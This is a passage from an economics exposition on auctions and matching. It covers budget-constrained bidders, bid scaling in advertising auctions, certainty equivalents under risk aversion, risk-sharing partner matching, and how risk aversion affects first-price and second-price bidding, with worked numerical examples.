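The difference is larger when budgets vary and values are high. Che and Gale (1994), in *Auctions with Budget-Constrained Buyers*, consider two bidders whose wealth is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and who both value the object at v, where v is at least 2. If the rival bids all their wealth, a first-price bid of b wins with probability b and gives an expected profit of (v − b)b. This rises until b = 1, so both bid everything they have. They do the same in a second-price auction. The seller therefore receives the larger budget, 2/3 on average, in a first-price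 auction and the smaller budget, 1/3 on average, in a second-price auction. If the object is worth 1, richer bidders hold some money back in the first-price auction and its revenue falls to about 0.58, while second-price revenue stays at 1/3.

*Revenue comparisons for auctions when bidders have arbitrary types* (Che and Gale, 2006) extends the revenue ranking to bidders who differ in their cash, credit limits and interest rates, as long as no bidder's marginal cost of money falls as they pay more. It compares each bidder with an imaginary one who has linear utility and no budget limit, and who would make the same bid in a second-price auction. For a bidder with a value of £100 and a budget of £50, the imaginary bidder values the object at £50. If each raises a first-price bid from £20 to £30, the real bidder's profit from winning falls by an eighth, from £80 to £70, while the imaginary bidder's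 falls by a third, from £30 to £20. The real bidder therefore has more reason to raise the bid for a better chance of winning, and bids at least as much as the imaginary one would against the same rivals.

So a first-price auction raises at least as much from the real bidders as it would from the imaginary ones. The imaginary bidders would pay the same on average in either auction, by revenue equivalence, and they would bid the same as the real bidders in a second-price auction. The first-price auction therefore raises at least as much from the real bidders as the second-price auction does.

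This argument assumes that all bidders' values and finances come from the same distribution. If one bidder is likely to be richer than another, a second-price auction can raise more. The ranking can also reverse when a seller offers two objects one after the other. Carolyn Pitchik and Andrew Schotter showed in 1988 that bidders in a second-price auction may then drive up the price of the first object to use up a rival's budget. *Auction design and order of sale with budget-constrained bidders*, by Bergmann and Konovalov, reports a laboratory experiment with three budget-limited bidders and two objects, in which the seller did better by selling the more valuable object first, as theory predicts.

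Bidders may also resist a format that costs them more. The 1994 paper by Che and Gale describes how the US Bureau of Land Management tried first-price auctions for timber rights and received higher winning bids on average. The bureau went back to open ascending auctions because the timber industry strongly preferred them.

### Scaling values when money gets dearer

Now suppose that buyers have utility v − c(p) with a convex cost of money c, like the advertiser who can also spend on other websites. Babaioff and colleagues ask how such a buyer should bid in a mechanism that is strategy-proof for quasi-linear buyers. Their answer is to multiply all values by the same factor,

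α = 1 / c′(P),

where P is what the buyer ends up paying and c′(P) is the utility lost by paying the last pound.

The factor comes from a curve showing the highest value the buyer can get for each total payment, given the other buyers' bids. The curve flattens as the payment grows, because the buyer takes the best bargains first. The buyer's utility is greatest where the curve has slope r = c′(P).

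A hypothetical second buyer has the same values and loses exactly r units of utility for every pound paid, so this buyer's utility is v − rp. Dividing by r gives v/r − p, which is quasi-linear, so the second buyer does best by reporting v/r. Both buyers want the point on the curve where the slope is r, so reporting v/r leads the original buyer to the right point too.

The buyer who went wrong under the generalized Vickrey rule valued a at 100 and b at 36, had a cost of money of p² for a payment of p, and faced prices of 7 for a and 2.9 for b. At a payment of 7, the buyer loses utility at a rate of 14 units per pound. Dividing both values by 14 gives about 7.14 for a and 2.57 for b, so the buyer wins a for 7, which is the better deal.

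Scaling isn't always enough when a buyer makes a single purchase of an indivisible object. If this buyer instead had linear utility and a budget of 5, option b would be the best affordable one, but no scaling factor leads to it, because any factor high enough to win b makes option a look even better. Babaioff and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that buyers can receive shares or probabilities of an outcome and care only about their expected payment. This assumption suits advertisers who take part in thousands of small auctions a day and watch their total spending.

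The right scaling factor depends on the payment, which depends on what others bid, so scaling is not a dominant strategy. But with scaling, the buyer has to adjust only one number, however many goods there are.

### Equilibria and their guarantees

Babaioff and colleagues give an example with two buyers and two divisible goods, such as advertising space on two pages. Buyer 1 values the first good at £200 and the second at £100, buyer 2 has the opposite values, and each has a budget of £50. If both bid honestly, each wins their favourite good for £100, which they can't pay. If both halve their bids, each still wins their favourite good, but for £50, and neither can do better.

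In another equilibrium, buyer 1 scales by 1/3 and buyer 2 by 2/3. Both then bid £66.67 for the first good. If buyer 1 gets three-quarters of it and buyer 2 gets the rest, both spend exactly £50. Any other division would break the equilibrium, since one buyer would go over budget and the other would have money left.

An equilibrium in which everyone scales correctly always exists if ties can be broken in a suitable way, which may depend on the buyers' values and costs. Ties don't matter if a small change in a bid always has a small effect on what the buyer gets and pays. Each buyer's utility then changes continuously with their scaling factor and has a single peak, so a standard fixed-point theorem guarantees an equilibrium. This condition is plausible in search advertising, where the chance of a click varies from one search to the next.

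Babaioff and colleagues prove two guarantees for simultaneous second-price auctions, in which buyers bid separately for each of several divisible goods and their values for the goods add up:

- Transferable welfare, which is the total that buyers would pay for what they get if they started with nothing, is at least half its maximum.
- If the seller sets reserve prices, revenue is at least half of what the seller could earn by offering the goods at those prices to one buyer after another, in the most profitable order.

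To prove the welfare guarantee, suppose a different allocation would give a buyer more of some good. Somebody else's bid was at least as high, so the good's price is at least this buyer's scaled value, v/c′(P). The buyer would pay at most this scaled value for the extra amount, because every further pound costs them at least c′(P). Switching therefore raises transferable welfare by at most the sum of the prices, which is the seller's revenue. Buyers never pay more than they are willing to, so revenue is at most the transferable welfare of the original allocation, and the other allocation's transferable welfare is at most twice that.

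Neither guarantee can be improved. Suppose two buyers each have a budget of 1. Buyer 1 wants only the first good and values it at 1. Buyer 2 values the first good at slightly more than 1 and the second at 1. If both bid honestly, buyer 2 wins both goods and pays 1 for the first and nothing for the second. Buyer 2 would pay at most 1 for both goods, but if buyer 1 got the first good and buyer 2 the second, together they would pay up to 2. With reserve prices of 1, buyer 2 may spend the whole budget on the first good and leave the second unsold, so the seller receives 1 instead of 2.

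The guarantees don't cover equilibria where someone uses the wrong factor. For example, a buyer with a tiny budget might bid their full value of 1 while a rival who values the good at 1/2 bids nothing. The first buyer gets the good for free, and neither can gain by changing their bid, but transferable welfare is only as large as the first buyer's budget. The first buyer's bid is risky because they couldn't pay if the rival started to compete.

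Some other auctions have similar guarantees. *Tight Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Auctions with Budgets* (2026) uses the same measure of welfare for buyers with hard budgets. In uniform-price auctions where each bidder names one price for all the units they want and nobody overbids, the maximum welfare is at most 2.188 times the equilibrium welfare, whether or not bidders have budgets. But in first-price formats, budgets make the worst case worse. Che and Gale compare averages for a single object, so their result is consistent with this one.

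### Constraints that leave the payment formula intact

Some buyers can afford to pay but can't make every bid. Berzack, Oshman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Optimal Auction Design for Constrained Buyers*, ask when a seller can still rely on Myerson's formula, which derives each buyer's expected payment from their chance of winning. They consider constraints that let a buyer with a higher value do anything a buyer with a lower value can, and that never stop an honest buyer in a one-off sale from paying up to the full value of what they get.

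These are some examples:

| Constraint | Does Myerson's formula still give the highest revenue? |
| --- | --- |
| The buyer can't bid above their true value, for instance because the seller checks it | Yes |
| The buyer can't take any risk of a loss | Yes |
| The buyer can't go into debt, even temporarily, during a sale that takes place in stages | Yes |
| The buyer has a hard budget | Not covered, because the budget caps the payment |

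The answer is also yes for a seller who wants to maximize total value, or a mixture of value and revenue. This isn't obvious, because constraints on buyers make honesty optimal in some auctions where it otherwise wouldn't be. For example, a seller with two units might offer both for 10 to a buyer who bids less than 6 per unit. A buyer who bids more gets only one unit, and pays either 6 or nothing with equal probability. A buyer who values each unit at 5 gains nothing by bidding honestly, but would gain 2 on average by bidding 6. If that buyer can't risk a loss, they can't make the higher bid, because they might pay 6 for a unit they value at 5.

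Myerson's argument used two inequalities, one for buyers who imitate a lower value and one for buyers who imitate a higher value. Constraints of this kind preserve the first inequality, which is enough to show that no auction can charge more than Myerson's formula for the same chances of winning. Berzack and colleagues then show that the seller also gains nothing by giving a buyer fewer units when their value is higher. Suppose an auction gives a buyer 1.2 units on average if their value is in the bottom 90% of its range, but only 1 unit if it is in the top 10%. The seller can instead treat the lowest 10% of values as it treated the highest 10%, and the rest as it treated the bottom 90%. This changes nothing for the other buyers, because each treatment is as common as before, but more units go to buyers with high values.

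A seller who wants to leave buyers with as much as possible can do better than the standard formula if the buyers can't risk a loss. With three such buyers, whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best standard auction gives the object to a random buyer for free, which leaves the buyers with 0.5 on average. Berzack and colleagues instead give it to the highest bidder, who pays their own bid with a small probability and otherwise pays nothing. Nobody overbids, because a buyer who did might have to pay more than the object is worth to them. The average payment is only 0.05, and the buyers keep 0.7 on average.

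### When to replace a standard auction

With one object, the seller has little reason to abandon the standard auction formats. A first-price auction is the better choice if the seller wants revenue and the bidders have similar finances. In a second-price auction, bidders do not have to guess what their rivals can afford. If there are several objects but each bidder may take only one, the seller can charge the lowest equilibrium prices even if budgets are private, except for numerical coincidences that can arise when utility curves have sudden drops.

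An advertising platform that sells many small goods to the same buyers can keep its second-price auctions too. It should let each advertiser set a single factor that multiplies all their bids, or adjust the factor for them as they spend. It should also use reserve prices, since budgets can leave a good with no serious competition, as in the example where buyer 2 won the second good for free.

The case for a clinching auction is strongest when a seller has several valuable units, the buyers have tight budgets, and the seller can find out what those budgets are. The seller could, for example, require bidders to prove that they have the money they claim. This would prevent them from overstating their budgets, which is the only profitable lie about budgets if the good is divisible. Requiring proof is less reliable for indivisible units, because Bhattacharya and colleagues found cases where bidders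 can also profit from understating their budgets.

The seller can also ease buyers' budget limits by letting them pay later. In the US government's auctions of offshore oil and gas leases, winners paid their bids and then royalties on what they extracted. According to Che and Gale's 1994 paper, royalties raised $17.3 billion between 1953 and 1982, equal to 41.9% of the revenue from the bids. However, a higher royalty gives the winner less reason to develop the site.

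## Transforming expected utility: certainty equivalents and transferable payoffs

When buyers know exactly what they will get at each price, any increasing rescaling of their utility leaves their choices unchanged. But most rescalings change the choices if the outcome is uncertain, as it is for a company that bids for an oil lease without knowing how much oil it will find. Some problems with uncertain outcomes still become linear in money if one calculates the expected utility of each option before rescaling.

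### Rescaling before and after averaging

Suppose a person's utility from having £x is √x. A coin toss that leaves them with either nothing or £100 gives them an expected utility of 5. The certainty equivalent of the toss, the sure amount they find equally good, is £25, because √25 = 5.

Squaring the utility function √x gives x, which ranks sure amounts in the same order but can rank lotteries differently. A person with utility x finds the toss as good as £50 and would choose it over a sure £40, whereas the person with utility √x would take the £40. The only rescalings that preserve the ranking of every lottery are multiplying utility by a positive number and adding a constant.

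This restriction applies to the utility of each outcome before averaging. Expected utilities can be squared after averaging, because squaring preserves their order. Converting them to certainty equivalents also preserves their order and expresses them in pounds. If the rescaled expected utility equals a value minus a payment, all the standard results apply.

### Risky objects at sure prices

This happens when bidders have constant absolute risk aversion, which means that their utility from a final wealth of x is −e^(−rx). The number r measures how much they dislike risk. Suppose that a bidder with wealth w buys an object of uncertain worth X for a price p:

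1. The bidder's expected utility is the average of −e^(−r(w + X − p)).
2. Wealth and price are certain, so one can take them out of the average. This gives −e^(−r(w − p)) times the average of e^(−rX).
3. Let C be −1/r times the logarithm of that last average. Expected utility is then −e^(−r(w + C − p)).
4. This increases with C − p, so the bidder ranks objects and prices by C − p.

C is the certainty equivalent of the object and does not depend on the bidder's wealth or the price. For example, a bidder with r = 0.01 would pay up to about £38 for an object that is equally likely to be worth nothing or £100, however rich they are. The bidder's preferences are therefore quasi-linear, and the Vickrey rule is strategy-proof and efficient if people report certainty equivalents as their values.

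Unlike most remedies for non-linear utility, this one also works for people who want several objects, as long as they value each bundle as a whole. If two objects like the one above depend on separate coin tosses, the pair is worth £76.00 to the same bidder. The pair is worth £56.60 if both depend on the same toss, and £100 if one pays exactly when the other doesn't.

The bidder's other income can be risky too. An object's value to the bidder is then the certainty equivalent of everything they would have with it, minus the certainty equivalent of what they would have without it. For example, a farmer with r = 0.01 who is equally likely to earn nothing or £100 would pay up to about £62 for a contract that pays £100 if they earn nothing.

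Apart from risk neutrality, constant absolute risk aversion is the only form of expected utility for which wealth never affects willingness to pay for a lottery. With logarithmic utility, an object worth nothing or £100 with equal chance is worth about £38.20 to someone with £100, but only about £35.70 to someone with £80. A buyer with £100 would pay the amount p that solves

(100 − p)(200 − p) = 100²,

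because comparing average logarithms is the same as comparing products.

This income effect can lead to the wrong choice of object under the generalized Vickrey rule. Suppose the buyer with £100 can have this risky object for £19 or another object, worth £30 for certain, for £10. Under the rule, the buyer gets the safe object, because 30 − 10 = 20 is more than 38.20 − 19 = 19.20. This leaves them with £120. But the risky object would leave them with £81 or £181, which they value as much as £121.10 for certain. Getting the safe object for £10 makes the buyer better off, so they mind risk less and would pay £10 more for the risky one, rather than the £8.20 implied by the rule.

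The effect almost disappears when the stakes are small. The same buyer would pay £49.88 for the risky object with wealth of £10,000, and £49.84 with £8,000. An auctioneer can safely treat absolute risk aversion as constant in such a sale, but not in one where bidders stake much of their wealth.

### When buyers gain from risk

Most economists think people's absolute risk aversion falls as they grow richer, as it does with logarithmic utility. Eso and White (2001), in *Precautionary Bidding in Auctions*, found that bidders with this kind of risk aversion are better off when the object's value is risky, because competition lowers the price by more than the risk costs the winner.

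Suppose two bidders have logarithmic utility and £100 each. One values an object at £80 and the other at £50. In a second-price auction, the first bidder pays £50 and ends up with £130, including the value of the object. Now suppose the object is equally likely to be worth £50 more or £50 less than each bidder's original value. The second bidder lowers their bid to £38.20. The first still wins and ends up with £91.80 or £191.80, which they find as good as £132.70 for certain.

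The price has fallen by £11.80, but the risk costs the winner only about £9.10. A bid is the price at which a bidder would just break even, so the losing bid reflects how much the risk would cost a bidder who gains nothing from the purchase. The winner pays less than their own bid, so they are better off and mind the risk less. With constant absolute risk aversion, the two amounts would be equal. Eso and White call that case a "certainty equivalent auction" because one can subtract the cost of the risk from each value and then ignore the risk.

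The seller therefore has two reasons to reduce the risk. Bidders will pay more for a safer object, and they no longer get the extra discount. Eso and White suggest this may be why some auctions let buyers cancel their purchase during a cooling-off period.

*An experimental study of precautionary bidding* found strong evidence that people in laboratory auctions reduce their bids by more than the cost of the risk. The experiment measured this reduction directly, which is difficult in real sales because outsiders cannot observe the bidders' risk aversion or the riskiness of the goods. The finding is a reason not to assume constant absolute risk aversion without checking.

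More risk-averse people also bid less for risky objects. Pease and Whitmeyer (2026), in *On Risk Aversion in Auctions*, call one bid safer than another if everyone who prefers it would still prefer it after becoming more risk-averse. Raising a bid in a second-price auction changes the outcome only when the best rival bid lies between the old bid and the new one. The bidder then gets a risky object instead of the known outcome of losing, so the lower bid is safer. This argument assumes that losing is the safe outcome. The conclusion reverses for the farmer's contract, because a farmer without the contract has a risky income, and a more risk-averse farmer would pay more for it.

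### Partners who share a risk

Certainty equivalents can also simplify assigning people to each other. Suppose men and women form couples, pool their uncertain incomes, and agree in advance how to divide each possible total. A matching is stable if everyone prefers their partner to being single, and no man and woman would both rather be with each other than with their current partners.

The problem is easy if utility is transferable, meaning that one partner can always give up one unit of utility to raise the other's by exactly one. Each couple then has a fixed total to divide, and the stable matchings are those that maximize the sum of these totals. In any other matching, the sum would rise if some people changed partners, so at least one new couple could make both its members better off.

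Expected utilities are rarely transferable as they stand, but a rescaling can sometimes make them so. Legros and Newman (2002), in *Beauty Is a Beast, Frog Is a Prince*, say that a market has a transferable-utility representation if there are increasing functions F for each man and G for each woman such that

F(his utility) + G(her utility) = h(him, her)

for every efficient division of the couple's income. The total h may depend on who the partners are, but not on how they divide the income.

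Each person must use the same scale with every possible partner. Galichon and Weber (2024) point out in *Matching under Imperfectly Transferable Utility* that a suitable scale is easy to find for two people who bargain in isolation, but usually impossible for a whole market. One of their examples is a labour market with a wage tax. If the tax rate is 20% everywhere, a firm that gives up £1 raises the worker's income by 80p, and measuring workers' utility in pounds before tax makes it transferable. If the rate depends on which worker joins which firm, generally no scale works for everyone.

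A stable matching maximizes total rescaled utility, so it does not always maximize output. In a simple version of Gola's model of co-workers, two high-skilled workers care only about their own wage. Two low-skilled workers each have utility equal to their wage plus the amount by which it exceeds their co-worker's. Two high-skilled workers produce 20 together, a mixed pair produces 14, and two low-skilled workers produce 4.

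Mixed pairs would produce 28 in total, and pairs with equal skills only 24. But moving £1 from a high-skilled worker to a low-skilled partner raises the partner's wage by 1 and improves their wage comparison by 2, so their utility is transferable only after dividing it by 3. The rescaled totals are about 18.7 for two mixed pairs and 21.3 for two equal ones, so workers with equal skills pair up. A high-skilled worker can earn 10 with the other high-skilled worker. To match that, a mixed pair would have to pay the low-skilled worker only 4, leaving them with a utility of 4 − 6 = −2, compared with 2 in a low-skilled pair.

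### Exponential utility and a worked matching

When everyone who shares a risk has constant absolute risk aversion, payoffs are transferable if measured in certainty equivalents. Let each person's risk tolerance be t = 1/r, where r is their coefficient of absolute risk aversion, and let Y be the couple's uncertain income.

1. In an efficient agreement, the ratio between the partners' marginal utilities must be the same for every possible income. Otherwise they could both gain by moving money from one outcome to another.
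2. With exponential utility, this means that partner 1 gets the fraction t₁/(t₁ + t₂) of the income plus a fixed sum k, and partner 2 gets the rest. The more tolerant partner takes more of the risk.
3. Let T = t₁ + t₂, and let L be the logarithm of the average of e^(−Y/T). The partners' certainty equivalents are then −t₁L + k and −t₂L − k.
4. They add up to −TL, whatever k is.

The couple therefore values its income like one person whose risk tolerance, T, is the sum of theirs. The partners can transfer certainty equivalents to each other pound for pound by changing k. If the income is normally distributed, their certainty equivalents add up to its mean minus the cost of the risk, which is its variance divided by 2T.

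Suppose there are two men and two women. One man and one woman each have a risk tolerance of 1, and the other man and woman each have a risk tolerance of 3. Every possible couple would have the same average income, with a variance of 1.

| Matching | Cost of risk in each couple | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Like with like | 1/(2 × 2) = 1/4 and 1/(2 × 6) = 1/12 | 1/3 |
| Unlike pairs | 1/(2 × 4) = 1/8 in both | 1/4 |

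The stable matching pairs the more cautious man with the more tolerant woman and the more tolerant man with the more cautious woman. Matching with the tolerant woman instead of the cautious one saves the cautious man 1/4 − 1/8 = 1/8 but saves the tolerant man only 1/8 − 1/12 = 1/24, so the cautious man can offer her more.

Li, Sun and colleagues use the same rescaling in *Risk Aversion in the Nash Bargaining Problem with Uncertainty* to reduce bargaining over a risky income to bargaining over a sure sum. It was already known that a person bargaining over a sure income gains if the other side becomes more risk-averse, because the other side is then more anxious to avoid a breakdown. With a risky income, the other side's greater risk aversion also leaves less to divide. If a man's risk tolerance is 1 and his partner's falls from 3 to 1, the cost of the risk doubles from 1/8 to 1/4, and he may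 end up worse off.

### Which utilities allow this

Li, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Assortative Matching and Risk Sharing*, report a theorem by the economist Sam Schulhofer-Wohl, who showed in 2006 exactly when certainty equivalents have a fixed sum in problems of this kind. Everyone's risk tolerance must be a linear function of their income, and the slope must be the same for everyone. With exponential utility, the slope is zero. If it is positive, person i's utility from an income of c has the form

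(c − θᵢ)^(1 − σ) / (1 − σ),

or ln(c − θᵢ) when σ = 1. People can differ in θᵢ, which acts like a minimum income if it is positive and like extra wealth if it is negative. But they must all have the same σ, because the slope is 1/σ.

Efficient partners divide the part of their income that exceeds θ₁ + θ₂ in the same proportions whatever their income turns out to be. If M is the certainty equivalent of this whole part for someone with the same σ and θ = 0, and partner 1 gets a fraction k of it, then partner 1's certainty equivalent is θ₁ + kM and partner 2's is θ₂ + (1 − k)M. The sum is therefore fixed at θ₁ + θ₂ + M for every k.

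Logarithmic utility belongs to this class, although it caused an income effect in the auction because the buyer paid a fixed price before knowing what the object was worth. Partners with logarithmic utility instead compensate each other by changing the fraction k, so the payment is larger in good years than in bad ones.

The class is still narrow. A common assumption in empirical work is constant relative risk aversion, which is the formula above with θ = 0 for everybody. As Chiappori and Reny (2016), in *Matching to share risk*, point out, such people must then all have the same risk aversion. Suppose instead that one partner has utility ln c and the other has −1/c, so that σ is 1 for the first and 2 for the second. Their joint income is £20,000 or £60,000 with equal chance. Here are their certainty equivalents under three efficient agreements:

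| Agreement | First partner | Second partner | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The first gets everything | £34,600 | 0 | £34,600 |
| The first gets £10,000 or £40,000, and the second £10,000 or £20,000 | £20,000 | £13,300 | £33,300 |
| The second gets everything | 0 | £30,000 | £30,000 |

The total depends on who gets more, so there is no single number for a matching to maximize.

Li and colleagues show that when everybody has the same utility function from this class, stable matchings minimize the total cost of risk, which helps predict how people with different risks pair up. If people own different amounts of the same risky asset, those who own the most pair with those who own the least, because the cost of risk grows faster than the couple's total holding. With exponential utility and normal returns, it grows with the square of that holding. For example, if two people own 1 unit each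 and two own 3 units each, pairing equal owners gives a total cost proportional to 2² + 6² = 40, compared with 4² + 4² = 32 for mixed pairs.

If the risks are independent and utility is exponential, every matching is equally good, because the cost of a couple's risk is the sum of the costs of each partner's risk. With other utilities in the class, the matching depends on how an unavoidable risk affects people's caution about a second risk. If it makes them more cautious, people with large risks pair with people with small ones, provided that absolute risk aversion also falls with wealth in a suitably strong sense. If a large unavoidable risk makes them less cautious, people with large risks may pair with each other.

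### Who pairs with whom when utility is not transferable

Without a common scale, the matching that produces the most in total may not be stable. Legros and Newman illustrate this with an example based on one by Gary Becker, in which men and women are each either low or high types. Two low types produce 4 together, a mixed couple produces 7, and two high types produce 9. If utility is transferable, mixed couples form, because two mixed couples produce 14 in total, while a low couple and a high couple produce 13. If partners must share equally, the high types choose each other, because each then gets 4.5 instead of 3.5.

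When only one type can transfer utility, the result depends on which type it is. If only low types can compensate their partners, mixed couples form. A low type can accept 2.5, leaving a high-type partner with 4.5, and still do better than the 2 they would get from sharing equally with another low type. If only high types can compensate their partners, a high type can get no more than 3.5 in a mixed couple, so high types pair with each other.

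For the general case, Legros and Newman provide a test that works directly with the divisions of utility each couple can achieve. In the example with risk tolerances of 1 and 3, suppose that every couple has an average income of 2:

1. Choose a level of utility for the cautious man, such as a certainty equivalent of 0.80.
2. Work out what each woman could have if she gave him that much. The cautious woman could have 1.75 − 0.80 = 0.95, and the tolerant one 1.875 − 0.80 = 1.075.
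3. Work out what the tolerant man could have if he gave each woman the same amount. He could have 1.875 − 0.95 = 0.925 with the cautious woman, but only about 1.917 − 1.075 = 0.842 with the tolerant one.

Opposites pair up if the tolerant man does better with the cautious woman at every level chosen in the first step. To see why, suppose that like were paired with like and the cautious man had 0.80. The tolerant woman would need at least 1.075, since otherwise the cautious man could make her a better offer. The tolerant man would then have at most 0.842, and would leave her for the cautious woman. If he does better with the tolerant woman at every level, like pairs with like.

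The test doesn't require transferable utility, and rescaling anyone's utility doesn't change its result. Legros and Newman also prove that if the comparison fails for some types and some level of utility, there is a population in which the predicted pattern doesn't hold. When a transferable-utility representation exists, the test reduces to comparing the couples' totals.

In one of Legros and Newman's applications, landowners with safe or risky projects hire workers with different amounts of wealth, and can't observe how hard the workers try. With logarithmic utility, rich workers end up on the safe projects, even though they mind risk less. A bonus matters less to a rich worker, so it has to be larger to make them work hard. This exposes them to more risk, which outweighs their greater tolerance for it. Legros and Newman suggest that this may explain why wealthy peasants in medieval Tuscany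 were more likely than poor ones to grow cereals, a safe crop, instead of vines.

For risk sharing, Legros and Newman proved that more risk-averse men match with less risk-averse women if a couple's income can take only two values, or if utility has one of a few special forms. Chiappori and Reny extended the result to any distribution of income and nearly any risk-averse preferences, as long as one can rank the men, and likewise the women, by risk aversion. They assume that all men face the same distribution of income, that the same holds among women, and that men's incomes are independent of women's. A stable matching then always exists, and every stable matching pairs the most risk-averse matched man with the least risk-averse matched woman, the second most risk-averse with the second least, and so on.

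Their proof compares the agreements a man could reach with two women, given the utility each woman requires. With the less risk-averse woman, he gets more when the couple's income is low and less when it is high. If he finds her at least as good a match as the other woman, a more risk-averse man must strictly prefer her, because the steadier income is worth more to him. The proof is harder than it would be with transferable utility because a man pays his partner with a schedule of incomes, and how much utility he loses by doing so depends on the shape of his utility function.

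If there are more men than women, risk aversion alone does not determine who stays single. Chiappori and Reny give an example with three men and two women, where everyone has constant absolute risk aversion and the women have r = 7:

| The men's values of r | Who stays single |
| --- | --- |
| 1, 2 and 3 | The most risk-averse man |
| 4, 5 and 6 | The least risk-averse man |
| 1, 4 and 7 | The man in the middle |

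A less risk-averse man is attractive because he will take on more of the couple's risk, but a very risk-averse man can also be attractive, since he has so much to lose from being single that he will accept a small share of the income.

These results suggest that risk aversion should differ more within couples than between them. Chiappori and Reny cite survey data in which half of married men were in a different risk-aversion class from their wives, even though there were only four broad classes. This is a problem for the many studies of risk sharing that treat each household as one person and assume that all households are equally risk-averse.

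Other motives can reverse the pattern. Gierlinger and Laczó (2018) studied partners who can't bind themselves to an agreement. More risk-averse people can credibly promise larger transfers, because they have more to lose if the arrangement ends. If individual risks are large and people discount the future enough, people then pair with others of similar risk aversion. *Sorting under Risk Sharing and Complementarities* finds that sharing risk tends to pair people with different skills, whereas real spouses tend to have similar ones. It concludes that skilled partners must add a lot to each other's productivity to outweigh the effect of risk sharing.

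Even when utility is not transferable, a designer can treat the assignment of partners like a sale of objects. The utility that each woman requires acts as her price, and her utility from being single is the reserve price. Each man chooses the woman who leaves him best off at these prices. The minimum-price rule gives every man the best outcome he can have in any stable matching, and if the designer knows the women's preferences, the men have no reason to lie. If the women must report their preferences too, they may gain by lying, because this matching gives each woman the lowest utility she can have in any stable matching.

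## Bids, revenue and the best auction when buyers are risk-averse

Risk aversion changes the best bid in a first-price auction, where buyers have to trade off profit against their chance of winning, but not in a second-price auction of an object whose value the buyer knows. As a result, the two auctions no longer raise the same revenue, and a seller can often do better with a different auction.

### The first-price bid

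Suppose n buyers have values drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A buyer with value v who wins with a bid of b has utility (v − b)^(1 − ρ), and a buyer who loses has 0. The number ρ measures risk aversion, from 0 for a risk-neutral buyer to nearly 1 for a very cautious one.

If every rival bids a fraction k of their value, a bid of b beats each of them with probability b/k, so the buyer's expected utility is

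(b/k)^(n − 1) (v − b)^(1 − ρ).

This is largest when (n − 1)/b = (1 − ρ)/(v − b), which gives

b = (n − 1)v / (n − ρ).

The bid is a fixed fraction of v that does not depend on k, so everyone bidding this way is an equilibrium.

In a first-price auction, two risk-neutral buyers each bid v/2, but if ρ = 1/2 they bid 2v/3. The higher of the two values is 2/3 on average, so the auction raises 4/9 on average. The lower value is 1/3 on average, and the second-price auction still raises that amount. First-price revenue also varies less, with a standard deviation of about 0.16 compared with 0.24. In general, the first-price auction raises n/(n − ρ) times as much as the second-price auction. With ρ = 1/2, the gap is 33% for two buyers and 5% for ten.

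Myerson's proof of revenue equivalence fails here because a sure price and an uncertain price with the same average do not give a buyer the same expected utility. With two buyers and ρ = 1/2, a buyer with a value of 0.6 wins 60% of the time in both auctions. In the first-price auction, that buyer pays 0.24 on average and has an expected utility of about 0.27. In the second-price auction, the buyer pays 0.18 on average and has an expected utility of about 0.31. These buyers therefore prefer the second-price auction, which matters if taking part is costly. James Smith and Dan Levin showed in 1996 that first-price auctions keep their revenue advantage when risk-averse bidders decide whether to enter, but their result excludes bidders whose absolute risk aversion falls with wealth, as it does here.

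### One rival who counts as two

A change of scale explains the formula. Write P(b) for the chance that a bid of b wins. Raising expected utility to the power 1/(1 − ρ) doesn't change which bid is best, and turns it into

P(b)^(1/(1 − ρ)) (v − b).

A buyer with risk aversion ρ chooses the bid b that maximizes the expected profit of a risk-neutral buyer who wins with probability P(b)^(1/(1 − ρ)). With two buyers and ρ = 1/2, that probability is P(b)², the chance of beating two independent rivals instead of one, so each buyer bids like a risk-neutral buyer with two rivals. In general, a buyer with n − 1 rivals bids like a risk-neutral buyer with (n − 1)/(1 − ρ) rivals. This is true for any distribution of values, as long as the values are independent and all buyers share the distribution.

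The seller earns less than with three risk-neutral buyers, who would bring in 1/2 on average, because the highest of two values is lower on average than the highest of three. The transformation works only if losing has a utility of exactly zero. If utility depends on total wealth, expected utility includes a separate term for losing, and raising the sum to a power no longer gives a simple product.

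A buyer who has linear utility but treats a probability of p as if it were p² also maximizes P(b)²(v − b), and so makes the same bids as a buyer with ρ = 1/2 in every first-price auction. James Cox, Vernon Smith and James Walker pointed out this equivalence in 1985. One therefore cannot tell from first-price bids whether a buyer is risk-averse or distorts probabilities in this way.

### When greater risk aversion raises bids

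Risk aversion raises first-price bids for a reason that doesn't depend on power utility. Suppose a buyer values an object at £100 and is choosing between bids of £60 and £70:

| Best rival bid | Gain from bidding £60 | Gain from bidding £70 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below £60 | £40 | £30 |
| Between £60 and £70 | 0 | £30 |
| Above £70 | 0 | 0 |

Where the choice of bid affects the outcome, the lower bid yields either £40 or nothing, and the higher bid yields £30 for certain. The higher bid works like insurance against losing, so a buyer who prefers it will still prefer it after becoming more risk-averse. Pease and Whitmeyer show that this holds whenever winning never leaves the buyer worse off than losing, and the lower bid's wins are at least as profitable as the extra wins that the higher bid brings. Both conditions hold if the buyer knows what the object is worth and what losing would leave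 them with.

Rivals also change their bids when everybody becomes more risk-averse. To allow for this, Pease and Whitmeyer write the slope of the equilibrium bid β(v) as

β′(v) = Λ(v) × [u(v − β(v)) − u(s)] / u′(v − β(v)).

Here s is what a loser ends up with, and Λ(v) is the proportional rate at which a buyer's chance of winning rises when they bid as if their value were slightly higher. The fraction is the utility gained by winning divided by the utility of one more pound of profit. Greater risk aversion makes this fraction larger, so bids rise faster from the same starting point and are at least as high at every value. With the power utility above, the fraction is (v − β)/(1 − ρ) and Λ is (n − 1)/v, which again gives the bid (n − 1)v/(n − ρ).

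The argument can fail if the object's worth is uncertain. Suppose it is equally likely to be worth £20 or £180. A bid of £70 may win an object worth £20, and a bid of £60 might have avoided that loss, so the higher bid is no longer clearly safer. In a second-price auction of such an object, the lower bid is safer, as the previous section explained, and greater risk aversion lowers equilibrium bids. Pease and Whitmeyer prove that bids fall in this way even if a buyer's value depends on what rivals know. They extend the result to sales of several identical units at the highest losing bid, if each buyer wants one unit.

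Pease and Whitmeyer report from earlier work that risk aversion still raises bids in first-price auctions with reserve prices or financial constraints, but need not do so when bidders don't know how many rivals they have. It lowers bids in auctions where people bid with securities instead of cash.

### Evidence from the laboratory

Vasserman and Watt (2021) review the theory and the laboratory and field evidence in *Risk Aversion and Auction Design*, and identify questions that still have little evidence. The best-known laboratory finding is that people in first-price auctions bid more than risk-neutral buyers would.

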